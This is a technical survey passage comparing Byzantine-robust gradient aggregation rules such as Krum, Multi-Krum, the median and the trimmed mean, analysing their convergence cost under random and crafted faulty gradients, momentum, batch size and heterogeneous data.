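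The geometric median also tolerates some growth in the share of random senders. Each vector pulls the result with unit force, and in high dimensions the random vectors pull in directions nearly at right angles to each other. The f random vectors therefore pull with a combined force of only about √f, while the h honest vectors can pull with a combined force of up to h. The result stays near the honest vectors as long as h is larger than √f, which allows up to 15 random senders out of 20.

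These results depend on the random senders being independent. If 10 of 20 workers send the same random vector, Krum returns one of the copies, and the geometric median also moves to them. A software bug could produce the same wrong gradient on many machines, even without an attacker. Operators cannot know in advance whether faulty workers will be independent, so Krum's tolerance of random gradients is not a reason to run it with a Byzantine majority.

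When half the workers are faulty, other kinds of fault can defeat robust rules even without coordination. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics (2026)* tested several standard robust rules with two of four workers multiplying their own honest update by −10, and half of the rules failed. The median and the trimmed mean are vulnerable to this fault. If the honest value for a parameter is 1, the server receives −10, −10, 1 and 1. Both the median and a trimmed mean that removes one value from each end return −4.5, so the model moves in the wrong direction.

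A server can tolerate a Byzantine majority only if it has information beyond the vectors it receives. Zeno, for example, scores each gradient against the server's own estimate of the true gradient. Yang and colleagues list Zeno as needing only one honest worker, but the server must get its estimate from a source that the Byzantine workers cannot corrupt.

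## Counting the rounds and the time to convergence

How many extra rounds a rule needs depends on the error variance of its output and on how large the true gradient still is.

### From error variance to rounds

Let ρ be the squared length of the noise in one honest gradient, dσ², divided by the squared length of the true gradient. If a rule has an error variance of vσ², the noise in its output has vρ times the squared length of the true gradient. In the equal-curvature model of McCandlish and colleagues, a round then makes 1/(1 + vρ) times as much progress as a noise-free round if the server uses the best learning rate for that rule.

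When ρ is 0.1, as it may be early in training, even Krum needs only 10 percent more rounds than noise-free training, and the median needs less than 2 percent more. When ρ is 1,000, the number of rounds is nearly proportional to v, and with six of the 20 workers sending random gradients, Krum needs almost 14 times as many rounds as Multi-Krum.

A single run can pass from one regime to the other, because the gradient shrinks as the model improves. Suppose that a noise-free round lowers the loss, measured from its minimum, by a small fraction p, and that the squared length of the gradient is proportional to the loss. Adding up the rounds it takes to bring the loss from L₀ down to L₁ gives

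rounds ≈ (1/p) · (ln(L₀/L₁) + v · (ρ₁ − ρ₀)),

where ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the values of ρ at the start and the end. The logarithm is the same for every rule. The next table applies the formula to 20 workers with six random senders, using the error variances derived earlier. It assumes that p is 1 percent and that ρ is 1 at the start, so ρ has risen to 100 by the time the loss has fallen to a hundredth.

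| Rule | Error variance (σ²) | Rounds to half the loss | To a tenth | To a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | 69 | 230 | 461 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 14 | 0.071 | 76 | 295 | 1,170 |
| Geometric median | 0.102 | 80 | 322 | 1,470 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.141 | 83 | 358 | 1,860 |
| Median | 0.160 | 85 | 375 | 2,050 |
| Krum | 1 | 169 | 1,130 | 10,400 |

Krum takes about twice as many rounds as Multi-Krum to halve the loss, but nine times as many to reduce it to a hundredth of its starting value. The median takes 12 percent more rounds than Multi-Krum to reach the first target and 75 percent more to reach the second. A comparison that counts rounds should therefore use at least two accuracy targets, one close to the best accuracy the model can reach.

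Many experiments keep the learning rate γ constant. If γ is small, the errors largely cancel from round to round, so the loss at first falls about equally fast under every unbiased rule. In the equal-curvature model, the loss then levels off near γvdσ²/4, where the noise undoes the progress of each round. With the same γ, this level is 14 times as high for Krum as for Multi-Krum. To reach the same level, Krum needs 1/14 of the learning rate and therefore about 14 times as many rounds.

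On an easy task, such as the digit test of Xie and colleagues, all these floors may be so low that the accuracy curves nearly coincide. On a harder task, Krum ends with lower accuracy when all the rules share a learning rate. If the rate is tuned for each rule, they may instead reach equal accuracy after very different numbers of rounds.

### What convergence theory adds

For convex losses, Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li relate the number of rounds to the number of workers in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018). Ordinary mini-batch training with n workers needs on the order of 1/(ε²n) rounds to bring the loss within ε of its minimum. The factor 1/n is the same one by which averaging reduces the variance. Their robust method needs on the order of

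1/(ε²n) + (f/n)²/ε²

rounds, and they prove that no method can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. The second term is the cost of protection against the worst possible Byzantine workers. Like the f/n term of Yin and colleagues, it does not shrink as workers are added at a fixed share. With 20 workers it exceeds the first term once five are Byzantine. With six, the sum is 2.8 times the first term alone, leaving out constants.

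Krum's convergence proof gives no number of rounds. In *Brief Announcement*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues show only that the model eventually reaches a region where the true gradient no longer exceeds the proof's threshold, which is 14.4√d·σ for six Byzantine workers out of 20. The guarantee stops once ρ exceeds about 1/208. Up to that point, Krum needs at most 0.5 percent more rounds than noise-free training, so the proof covers only the stage where the choice of rule barely affects speed. Training can continue past it, because Krum still returns honest vectors when the random gradients are large.

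*Garfield* (Guerraoui, Guirguis and colleagues, 2020) lists a similar condition for the median alongside Krum's. With 14 honest workers, the median's condition requires ρ to be below 1/14. The Garfield software library for training with Byzantine workers includes a script that runs a few training steps, estimates the true gradient from a very large batch and reports how often each rule meets its condition. An experimenter can use the same measurement to find ρ and predict whether the rules will differ in speed.

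### The 2017 Krum experiments

The first experiments with Krum appeared in the conference version of the paper by Blanchard and colleagues, and used MNIST and spambase (a set of 4,601 emails). The main result, according to the paper's NeurIPS reviews, was that Krum's error stayed far above that of plain averaging when no workers were Byzantine, but Krum did better than averaging when a third of them were.

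Each honest worker computed its gradient on only three examples, which one reviewer called arbitrary. These small batches make the gradients very noisy, and Krum performs worst relative to averaging when gradients are noisy. In 500 rounds, Krum would use only 1,500 examples, or 2.5 percent of the MNIST training set.

When workers send large random gradients, plain averaging fails well before a third of them are Byzantine. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found that averaging scored 9.93 percent, no better than guessing among ten classes, when only two of 20 workers sent such gradients, and they report that even one is devastating. These results contradict another reviewer's conclusion that Krum is useful only when at least a third of the workers are Byzantine, and that averaging would remain competitive at realistic fault rates.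 The reviewer's objection does hold when every worker is honest, since Krum's extra rounds then bring no benefit.

Blanchard and colleagues also measured how much Krum slows training by comparing errors at round 500 for mini-batches of different sizes. A reviewer pointed out that 500 rounds with 100 examples per batch, near the upper end of the range, use 50,000 examples, which is less than one pass through MNIST. The test therefore measures speed early in training and shows little about final accuracy.

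The variance formula predicts that batch size has a large effect in such a test. Increasing the batch from three to 100 examples divides σ², and hence ρ, by 33. If ρ is 20 with the small batch, Krum needs 10.5 times as many rounds as the fault-free average of 20 workers. With the large batch, ρ is 0.6 and Krum needs about 1.6 times as many. But each worker has to process 33 times as many examples per round. *On the Effect of Batch Size in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* notes that very large batches leave too few updates if the total amount of gradient computation is fixed. Momentum can reduce the noise without larger batches.

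Multi-Krum is the other way to recover the lost speed. The reviewer who objected to m = n − f also asked for other values of m, to show how much each additional vector helps. For the 20 workers in the table above, the formula gives 10,400 rounds to reach a hundredth of the loss with m = 1, 3,760 with m = 3, 1,870 with m = 7 and 1,170 with m = 14. Averaging three vectors therefore takes nearly two thirds fewer rounds than Krum. With m = 7, Multi-Krum is about as fast as the trimmed mean.

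### Krum at 1/n of averaging's speed

One of the NeurIPS reviewers asked whether Krum's performance loss has a limit. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019) address this in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, where they define a rule's slowdown as the number of steps averaging takes to converge divided by the number the rule takes, so a smaller value means a slower rule. Krum uses one gradient per round and averaging uses n, so Krum's slowdown can be as low as 1/n even when no worker is Byzantine. They argue that a rule should instead achieve (n − f)/n by using all the honest gradients. With n = 20 workers, of which f = 6 are Byzantine, that is 0.7, compared with 0.05 for Krum.

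Krum's speed relative to averaging approaches 1/n only when noise dominates. For 20 workers, the variance formula puts this relative speed at (1 + 0.05ρ)/(1 + ρ), which is about 0.5 when ρ is 1, 0.1 when ρ is 20, and close to 0.05 only when ρ is in the hundreds. Krum is therefore about half as fast as averaging early in a typical run, and loses most of its relative speed near the end.

The same calculation gives the slowdown for the other rules when six of 20 workers send large random gradients. When noise dominates, Multi-Krum with m = 14 reaches the desired 0.7, the geometric median 0.49, the trimmed mean 0.35 and the median 0.31. *Garfield* also describes Multi-Krum as converging faster than the median.

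El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose Multi-Bulyan, which runs Multi-Krum repeatedly and then combines the results separately for each parameter. They give its slowdown as (n − f)/n in the abstract but as about (n − 2f)/n in the introduction. With n = 20 workers, of which f = 4 are Byzantine, the most that the rule allows, these are 0.8 and 0.6. Their experiments measure the time the server spends on aggregation and the highest accuracy reached, so the slowdown figures are theoretical.

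They also describe how noise can help. A neural network's loss has local minima, where the gradient is zero although lower losses exist elsewhere, and a mildly wrong update can push the model out of one. The variance formula doesn't include this effect, so it may overstate the harm from small amounts of noise. A robust rule should still keep random gradients with s = 200 out of the update entirely.

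### A study that seems to favour Krum over the median

Li and colleagues describe the median's convergence as "very slow" and Krum's accuracy as good until half the workers are Byzantine. This appears to contradict the studies in which Krum was the slowest rule, but in their results for random gradients, the median did better than Krum.

They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They used 20 workers, random gradients with s = 200, and a learning rate of 0.03 for every rule. Their own rule, BrSGD, discards vectors far from the median and averages those that most often lie on the majority's side of the mean.

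| Rule | Accuracy with 25% random senders | Accuracy with 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 9.93% | 9.93% |
| Krum | 79.56% | 79.62% |
| BrSGD | 84.56% | 83.29% |
| Median | 85.40% | 86.78% |

Krum finished about six points behind the median at the lower share and seven at the higher one. A shared, fixed learning rate should produce this kind of gap, because Krum's loss levels off at a higher value. Krum's accuracy also hardly changed between the two shares, as expected from its constant error variance of σ².

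The remarks about a slow median and a late drop for Krum appear to refer to other attacks. In one, each Byzantine worker sends the sum of the honest gradients multiplied by −10¹⁰. With five such workers among 20, every parameter's median moves by about 0.4σ in the direction opposite the honest average in every round, which cancels much of the useful update. As in other one-sided attacks, the median can then fall behind Krum, which rejects the distant vectors. In another attack, Byzantine workers train on wrong labels, and Krum's accuracy fell from 78.6 percent when a quarter of the workers were Byzantine to 68.8 percent when half were.

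Some of the accuracies are hard to explain. The median did better with ten random senders than with five, although with ten it should let a few random values through. Plain averaging scored 85.87 percent when two workers multiplied their gradients by 10¹⁰, which should have made the model useless. The paper gives one accuracy per setting with no measure of spread, so differences of two or three points mean little, but Krum's deficit is larger and agrees with the theory.

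### From rounds to hours

Training time is the number of rounds multiplied by the length of a round. A rule that needs fewer rounds can still take more time overall if it makes each round much longer.

Using Garfield, Guerraoui and colleagues measured a 22 percent overhead for Byzantine resilience on GPUs, compared with a system that tolerates only crashed machines. Communication accounted for more than 75 percent of that overhead and robust aggregation for 11 percent. On those figures, the aggregation rule adds only 2 or 3 percent to the length of a round.

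A rough calculation shows why communication takes so much longer than aggregation. ResNet-50, one of the image networks trained with Garfield, has 23.5 million parameters, or 89.8 megabytes. Ten workers send about 900 megabytes per round, which would take 0.7 seconds over a 10-gigabit link. By comparison, Garfield averaged fewer than 15 vectors of ten million entries in about 8 milliseconds. A plain average can avoid the communication bottleneck because machines can add up the gradients on the way, but a robust rule needs each worker's vector separately.

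In the same timing test, the median was nearly as fast as the average, while Multi-Krum's time grew with the square of the number of workers. The median is fast on GPUs because Guerraoui and colleagues wrote a version that orders values almost without branching. Ordinary selection algorithms branch differently for each parameter, which GPUs handle poorly.

To bring the loss down to a hundredth, the median is predicted to need 75 percent more rounds than Multi-Krum, so Multi-Krum finishes first unless its rounds last at least 75 percent longer. Judging by these measurements, that is unlikely with 10 or 20 workers and a large convolutional network. Krum computes the same distances as Multi-Krum, so its rounds take about as long, but it needs many more of them.

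Small, fully connected models can reverse the order of the median and Multi-Krum. Multi-Krum computes the distance between every pair of gradient vectors. Twenty workers produce 190 pairs, and each distance takes about three operations per parameter, for a total of 570 per parameter. Computing a gradient for the digit network takes about six operations per parameter and example, or 192 per parameter for a mini-batch of 32. On equal hardware, the server would therefore spend about three times as long on the distances as each worker spends on its gradient. A convolutional network uses each parameter at many positions in an image, so its gradients take far longer to compute, while the distances take no longer for the same number of parameters.

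Garfield also reports a test on CIFAR-10 in which the number of rounds hardly changed. The Byzantine-resilient systems needed less than 1 percent more iterations than the crash-tolerant one, and most systems ended with nearly the same accuracy. Gradient noise was probably not the limiting factor there. Guerraoui and colleagues report accuracy losses of up to 10 percent elsewhere, but say that these become obvious only in large deployments.

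Protecting the server as well adds more overhead. Guerraoui and colleagues found that tolerating Byzantine servers added 53 percent overhead compared with tolerating only Byzantine workers. *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* (2019), which describes another system with several servers, reports an overhead of about 32 percent over a plain system. An operator who trusts the server avoids this overhead. All these percentages come from older hardware. Faster GPUs shorten the gradient computation, so communication takes up a larger share of each round unless the network improves at the same pace.

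Garfield can also shorten rounds by letting the server continue once a set number of gradients has arrived. With 20 workers, six of them Byzantine, the server could wait for the fastest 14. But a random sender has no gradient to compute, so its vector is likely to be among the first to arrive. If all six are, only eight of the 14 vectors are honest, and the median's error variance rises from 0.16σ² to 0.34σ². When noise dominates, training takes about 2.1 times as many rounds, so the shortcut saves time only if it cuts the length of a round by more than half. The shortcut doesn't work with Multi-Krum in this case, because Multi-Krum's guarantee for six Byzantine workers requires at least 15 vectors.

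## Adjusting batch size, momentum and data split

The gaps between the rules depend on both the share of random senders and the distance between honest vectors. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020), an early source for momentum in this setting, defines a rule as robust if its squared error is at most proportional to the share of Byzantine workers times the squared distance between honest vectors. Larger batches and momentum both tighten this bound by reducing the spread caused by gradient noise, but they don't remove the spread caused by workers holding different data.

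### Larger batches

Suppose six of 20 workers send large random gradients, and the noise in one honest gradient has 20 times the squared length of the true gradient. By the formula for rounds, Krum then needs 8.6 times as many rounds as Multi-Krum with m = 14, and the median needs 1.7 times as many. With batches four times as large, these ratios fall to 4.4 and 1.3, and with batches 16 times as large, to 2.1 and 1.1. Krum gains the most from larger batches because its output is the noisiest of the three.

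Yang, Shi and Li (2023), in *On the Optimal Batch Size for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, fix the total amount of computation, so larger batches leave fewer updates. They prove that the batch size that minimises their error bound grows with the share of Byzantine workers. As that share rises from 10 to 40 percent, their formula increases the batch size by a factor of 1.8 to 2.9, depending on a constant specific to the aggregation rule. This bound covers the worst case, but Krum's error under large random gradients is the same at every share, so a higher share is no reason to enlarge Krum's batches.

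### Local momentum

With local momentum, each honest worker sends a running average of its gradients,

mₜ = β·mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)·gₜ,

where gₜ is the latest gradient and β is the weight on the past. If the noise is independent from round to round, the variance of the running average settles at

(1 − β)²(1 + β² + β⁴ + …) · σ² = (1 − β)/(1 + β) · σ².

For β = 0.9, this is 0.1/1.9, or 1/19, of the original variance. A worker that sets its initial momentum to its first gradient needs about 20 rounds to get close to that level. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) derives the same variance and notes a drawback: momentum follows an average of past true gradients instead of the current one. With β = 0.9, the average age of those gradients is nine rounds.

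The factor of 19 overstates momentum's benefit for a plain average of honest workers. Successive momentum vectors share most of their gradients, so their errors are correlated and cancel slowly. Over many rounds at a small learning rate, plain averaging leaves as much noise in the model with momentum as without it. Krum and the median do benefit, because part of their error changes from round to round. The next table lists the calculated long-run noise when six of 20 workers send large random gradients, in units of σ² per round.

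| Rule | No momentum | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum, m = 14 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| Median | 0.160 | 0.081 |
| Krum | 1 | 0.12 or more |

The value for Krum assumes that it picks an honest worker at random in each round. In practice, momentum vectors change slowly, so Krum will often pick the same worker for several rounds, which increases its noise. If it always picked the same worker, momentum would have no long-run benefit for Krum.

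Momentum also makes the distribution of each worker's vector more symmetric, which reduces the median's bias when gradients are skewed. For mild skewness, β = 0.9 shrinks the distance between the median and the mean by a factor of about 14, as would a batch 14 times as large.

### Momentum exposes smaller random gradients

Krum chooses random vectors over honest ones when their scale s is below the honest noise and the true gradient is small. Momentum with β = 0.9 reduces the honest noise, and with it the threshold for s, from σ to σ/√19, or 0.23σ. This protects Krum from random gradients with s = 0.5σ, which would otherwise defeat it. Momentum also delays the damage from workers that send near-zero vectors. With six such workers among 20, Krum starts choosing their vectors when the length of the true gradient drops below 0.36√d·σ, instead of 1.56√d·σ without momentum.

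This holds if the random vector replaces the momentum vector. If a faulty chip randomises the gradient and the worker then applies momentum as usual, the random values shrink by the same factor as the honest workers' noise, and the threshold stays at s = σ. Experimenters should report whether the random values enter before or after the momentum step.

Momentum also prolongs brief faults. A single gradient 1,000 times its normal size enters the running average with weight 0.1 and takes about 44 rounds to shrink to the size of a normal gradient. The largest finite gradients that Altenbernd and colleagues saw, with a length of about 10¹⁹, would take nearly 390 rounds. A NaN never leaves the average. The server's f therefore has to cover every worker with a recent fault, unless the workers check their gradients before adding them to the average.

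### The error that momentum cannot remove

Ruan and colleagues analyse training with and without local momentum for any rule with robustness coefficient κ. They describe data heterogeneity with two numbers, G and the B that also limits f when workers hold different data. The average squared distance between an honest worker's true gradient and the honest average ∇f is at most G² + B²‖∇f‖². G therefore measures the disagreement that remains when the overall gradient is zero. Leaving out constants and the starting loss, the squared gradient averaged over T rounds is at most of the order of

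- 1/((1 − κB²)√T) + κ(σ² + G²)/(1 − κB²) without momentum, and
- 1/((1 − κB²)√T) + κG²/(1 − κB²) with momentum.

Here σ² is the total over all parameters. The term with √T shrinks as training continues, and momentum doesn't make it shrink faster. The other term is an error floor, which further training does not reduce. Momentum removes σ² from the floor but leaves G².

The σ² part vanishes only because β increases with the length of the run in the theorem. At the largest learning rate the theorem allows, a run of 30,000 rounds uses β ≈ 0.994, which cuts the noise variance to about 1/345. With β fixed at 0.9, the σ² part would shrink by a factor of 19 and no further.

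The bounds also require κB² to be small enough. Without momentum, it must be below 1, and this limit falls as the learning rate rises. The aggregation rule therefore has to be more accurate when workers' data are very different. For six Byzantine workers out of 20, the coefficients of Krum and both medians are at least 1.8 and that of Multi-Krum is at least 3.0, so none of them meets the condition if B² is 1. The trimmed mean might meet it, since the range for its coefficient starts at 0.75.

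Ruan and colleagues prove that both floors are tight by constructing cases that reach them. One case that reaches the noise floor has two honest workers with the same data and one parameter, whose gradient noise is +σ or −σ at random. The rule returns the average of their gradients, shifted by √κ times their spread and always in the same direction. The two noises differ in half the rounds, so the shift averages √κ·σ/2, and training settles where the true gradient has that size, even at a lower learning rate. Random gradients don't shift the result consistently in one direction, so if the honest noise is symmetric and the workers' data are alike, the median's errors average out at a low learning rate.

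### What the attack-free runs show

Ruan and colleagues tested four rules with 17 workers: Multi-Krum with m = 4, the trimmed mean, the median and the geometric median. In the runs with attacks, four of the workers were Byzantine and trained on wrong labels, reversed their gradients or sent crafted vectors. None sent random gradients. The runs without attacks are better evidence for random gradients, because after a rule rejects large random vectors, the honest workers' gradients still vary as much as they would without an attack.

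The digit task used a network with one hidden layer, trained on batches of 1 or 64 examples. A parameter α controlled how similar the workers' mixes of digits were. At α = 10 the mixes were similar, and at α = 0.1 most of each worker's examples came from a few digits. The baseline averaged the honest workers' gradients and used momentum.

| Batch | Workers' data | Without momentum | With β = 0.9 |
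|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Very different | Below the baseline | About the same as without |
| 1 | Similar | Far below the baseline | Close to the baseline |
| 1 | Very different | Below the baseline | Better, but still below the baseline |

These results match the theorem's prediction. When workers had similar data, noise was the main problem, and momentum nearly solved it. When their data was very different, momentum didn't close the gap, even with large batches. On CIFAR-10, with a larger network, batches of 4 and α = 0.5, momentum again helped every rule without closing the gap.

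Ruan and colleagues tuned the initial learning rate and lowered it during each run, which should have limited the effect of symmetric noise. The results at a batch size of 1 are worse than such noise alone would suggest. Gradients from single examples are often very skewed, so bias is a plausible cause.

### Why different data hurt Krum and the median

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an example with no Byzantine workers, in which 11 of 21 workers send −1 and ten send +1. The average is about −0.05, but Krum, the median and the geometric median all return the majority value, −1, so the information from almost half the workers' data is lost. Larger batches don't help, because they only make each worker's estimate of its own −1 or +1 more precise.

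They then trained on digits with 20 honest workers, making each digit rarer than the one before. In one setting every worker drew from the same distribution, and in the other the workers held different digits. The last column adds bucketing, which averages the workers' vectors in random pairs before applying the rule.

| Rule | Same distribution | Different data | Different data, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
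| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 97.3% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 95.6% |

An accuracy below 90 percent here means the model had learned only the two or three most common digits. Splitting the data by class can therefore make a rule look vulnerable to random gradients when it would fail even without them, which is another reason to include a run with f = 0.

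### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

In bucketing, the server shuffles the workers in every round, averages their vectors in groups of s and passes the group averages to the aggregation rule. The squared distance between honest vectors falls by a factor of s, but one random vector corrupts its group's average, so the share of Byzantine inputs can grow by the same factor. Karimireddy and colleagues prove their guarantee for the median only if this share is below one half after grouping, and for Krum only if it is below one quarter.

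When 30 percent of workers send random gradients, even pairs are too large for the median. With six random senders among 20 workers, at least half of the ten pairs contain a random vector in 87 percent of rounds. Large random values then reach the median in many parameters and ruin the model. With up to four random senders, pairing is safe for the median but helps little if the workers have similar data and the noise is normal. With two workers sending large random gradients, pairing halves Krum's error variance but raises the median's from about 0.10σ² to 0.12σ², because each random gradient also spoils the honest one it is paired with.

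Nearest-neighbour mixing, which Allouah and colleagues introduced, avoids the random grouping. The server replaces each vector with the average of its n − f nearest vectors, counting itself, and then applies the rule. When the random gradients are large, the n − f vectors nearest to any honest vector are the honest ones, so mixing replaces every honest vector with the honest average. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean then all return that average, with error variance σ²/h, the same as Multi-Krum with m = h. Mixing takes about n²d operations, like Krum, and needs a correct f.

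The worst-case guarantee for mixing is less impressive. Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing changes a coefficient of κ to at most 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f) when f of n workers are Byzantine. For the median with 20 workers, this lowers the published bound from 4.5 to 2.3 if one worker is Byzantine, but does not improve it if two or more are.

Mixing still had a large effect in the experiments. In the mildest attack tested, four of 17 workers copied an honest worker, and the workers held very different digit data. Mixing raised Krum's best accuracy during the run from 86.8 to 97.7 percent and the median's from 64.0 to 97.4 percent. With bucketing instead, Krum reached 94.9 percent and the median 94.4 percent. Fault-free training reached 98.0 percent.

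### Too small or too large an f

Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, tested the trimmed mean with wrong values of f against Byzantine workers that sent random gradients. Sixteen workers trained a network on CIFAR-10, running 49 or 98 local steps between exchanges. None or four of them sent vectors drawn from N(0, 5), so s was about 2.2 if 5 is the variance. The table gives test accuracy when the workers' data were very different (α = 0.1) and when they were similar (α = 10).

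| f given to the server | No random senders, different data | No random senders, similar data | Four random senders, different data | Four random senders, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 53.0% | 79.6% | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

An estimate too low by one was enough to ruin training. Some random values survive trimming, as may have happened in Al-Masri's test. They survive in one parameter out of eight with f set to 3, and in five out of eight with f set to 2.

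Overestimating f, the number of Byzantine workers, does more harm when the workers' data differ more. Raising the estimate f̂ from 4 to 7 lost 1.8 points when the workers had similar data and 10.9 points when they had very different data. Chen and colleagues prove that a rule built to tolerate f̂ Byzantine workers, when only f are present, has a coefficient of at least f̂/(n − f − f̂), a bound that rises from 0.5 to 1.4 in this test. The coefficient multiplies G² in the error floor, so overestimating f matters most when G is large.

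When workers held very different data, the trimmed mean with f = 4 scored higher with four random senders (54.6 percent) than with none (48.5 percent). The server discards four honest values per parameter when the random senders are present and eight when they are not. These are single figures without a measure of spread, but they suggest that discarding honest values did more harm than the random gradients. It is still right to err toward a higher f, but each unnecessary increase does substantial harm when workers hold different data.

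### Normalised momentum

Yang, Shi and Li found that large batches lowered accuracy even without an attack. To fix this, they divided the aggregated momentum by its length, so that the learning rate alone sets the length of every update. Two papers from 2026 extend the idea to workers with different data.

*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness* covers losses whose curvature can grow with the gradient, where an ordinary step may overshoot badly. It proves that the gradient's length falls as K^(−1/4) over K rounds, down to a floor proportional to the rule's coefficient times the data heterogeneity. In its digit test, three of 20 workers reversed their gradients, and the server applied nearest-neighbour mixing before each rule. Normalised momentum reached about 86 percent accuracy, and ordinary momentum with the same kind of falling learning rate reached 82 percent. With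 wrong labels, the methods were about equally accurate. Values of β from 0.9 to 0.99 worked best.

*Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) measures vectors in ways other than ordinary length. One choice gives a robust version of Muon, an optimiser that rescales each weight matrix's update to act about equally strongly in all directions. Under attack, this version was more accurate than ordinary and normalised gradient descent on CIFAR-10, and also did better on a language model with 38 million parameters. The error floor due to data heterogeneity also remains in the paper's theory.

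Normalising updates makes the best learning rate less sensitive to the choice of aggregation rule. Suppose the noise in Krum's output has 20 times the squared length of the true gradient. In the equal-curvature model, a learning rate tuned for noise-free training is then 21 times too high for Krum. With normalised updates, the step is only 4.6 times too long.

However, normalisation makes small random gradients more dangerous. When Krum selects a random vector close to zero, an ordinary update barely moves the model, but a normalised update takes a full-length step in a random direction. If the server has substituted a zero vector for a missing worker's gradient and Krum selects it, normalisation divides by zero. A server that normalises should skip the update when the aggregated vector is far shorter than usual.

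## Checking the choice against gradients designed to do harm

An aggregation rule that works well against random gradients may still fail against gradients designed to do harm. Random errors point in a different direction each round and partly cancel, while crafted gradients can push the model the same way every time. Crafted gradients can also be so close to the honest ones that a rule based on distances accepts them.

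### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) gives an example with one parameter. Three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, so the honest average is 0.1. Two Byzantine workers send −4 and −2. The median of the five values is −0.1, so the model moves in the wrong direction.

If the two workers sent large random values instead, each value would be equally likely to land above or below the honest ones.

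| Position of the two Byzantine values | Median | Frequency with random senders | Frequency with coordinated senders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both below | −0.1 | 25% | 100% |
| One on each side | 0.1 | 50% | 0% |
| Both above | 0.3 | 25% | 0% |
| Average median over many rounds | | 0.1 | −0.1 |

When some workers send random gradients, the median is wrong in half the rounds but right on average, whereas coordinated workers make it wrong by the same amount in every round.

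In a single round, random and one-sided gradients affect the median by similar amounts. With six Byzantine workers out of 20, the median's typical error is 0.40σ if they send large random gradients, and its average shift is 0.56σ if all six values land on the same side. Over 500 rounds, the random errors add up to only about 9σ, because the sum of independent errors grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while the constant shift adds up to 280σ.

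### Close to the honest average, but pointing the wrong way

Most robustness proofs, including those for the robustness coefficient, limit the distance between a rule's output and the average of the honest gradients. Xie and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because the loss falls only if the output points broadly in the same direction as the true gradient. As the model improves, the gradient shrinks but the noise remains, so an error within the proven limit can eventually be larger than the gradient.

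For example, if 12 of 25 workers send values below all the honest ones, the median is the lowest honest value. With normal noise, that value has the wrong sign on average whenever the true gradient is positive but smaller than 1.67σ. If 6 of 20 workers do this, the threshold is 0.56σ.

Models with many parameters have another weakness. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) points out that a small disagreement in every parameter can produce the same distance as a huge one in a single parameter. In the digit network, a typical honest vector is about 344σ from the true gradient, so a vector that is wrong by 300σ in one parameter and exactly right in all the others is closer to it than the honest vectors are. Krum may return such a vector. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean can't return it, because their output for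 each parameter stays within the range of the honest values.

### Very long reversed gradients

In their 2018 experiments, Xie and colleagues also ran an "omniscient" test, in which the Byzantine workers know every honest gradient. Six of 20 workers sent the sum of the honest gradients, reversed and enlarged by a factor of 10²⁰. The tasks and the number of Byzantine workers were the same as in the random-gradient test, but the ranking changed:

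- The mean-around-median still performed as if there were no faults, and Multi-Krum was slightly behind it.
- Krum was slower but reached the same final accuracy.
- The median and the geometric median, which had coped well with random gradients, converged to bad solutions.
- The plain average and the medoid failed.

Krum did well because the reversed vectors were so far from the honest gradients. It rejected them as easily as large random ones and returned an honest gradient.

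The geometric median gives distant vectors the same pull as near ones. Six random vectors together pull only about 2.4 times as hard as one, but six vectors pointing the same way pull six times as hard. By our calculation, six aligned vectors can reverse the update once the squared length of the noise in one honest gradient is about seven times that of the true gradient.

Xie and colleagues attributed the median's poor result to larger variance. A better explanation, from their 2019 paper, is that the Byzantine values all lie on the side opposite the honest average. Extra variance alone would mainly slow training, whereas a constant shift can lead to a bad solution.

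### Short reversed gradients

Krum's success depended on the length of the vectors that the Byzantine workers sent. For *Fall of Empires*, Xie and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and a mini-batch of 50. After some training progress, the Byzantine workers began sending the average of the honest gradients with its sign reversed, scaled to various lengths. Xie and colleagues averaged the results of each experiment over ten runs.

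| Length relative to the honest average | Median, 12 Byzantine workers | Krum, 11 Byzantine workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stopped improving | Not tested |
| 0.1 | Failed | Failed |
| 0.5 and 1 | Not tested | Failed |
| 10 | Failed | Withstood the attack |

The median failed at both lengths. Long vectors push it to the edge of the honest values. Short vectors put 12 values near zero, and the median is one of those 12 unless all 13 honest values have the same sign. For a parameter whose true gradient is small compared with the noise, the honest values all share a sign only about once in 4,000 rounds.

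Krum fails because the Byzantine vectors are identical, which lowers their scores. With 11 copies among 25 vectors, only two of the 12 distances in a copy's score are above zero, so Krum selects a copy unless those two distances are very large.

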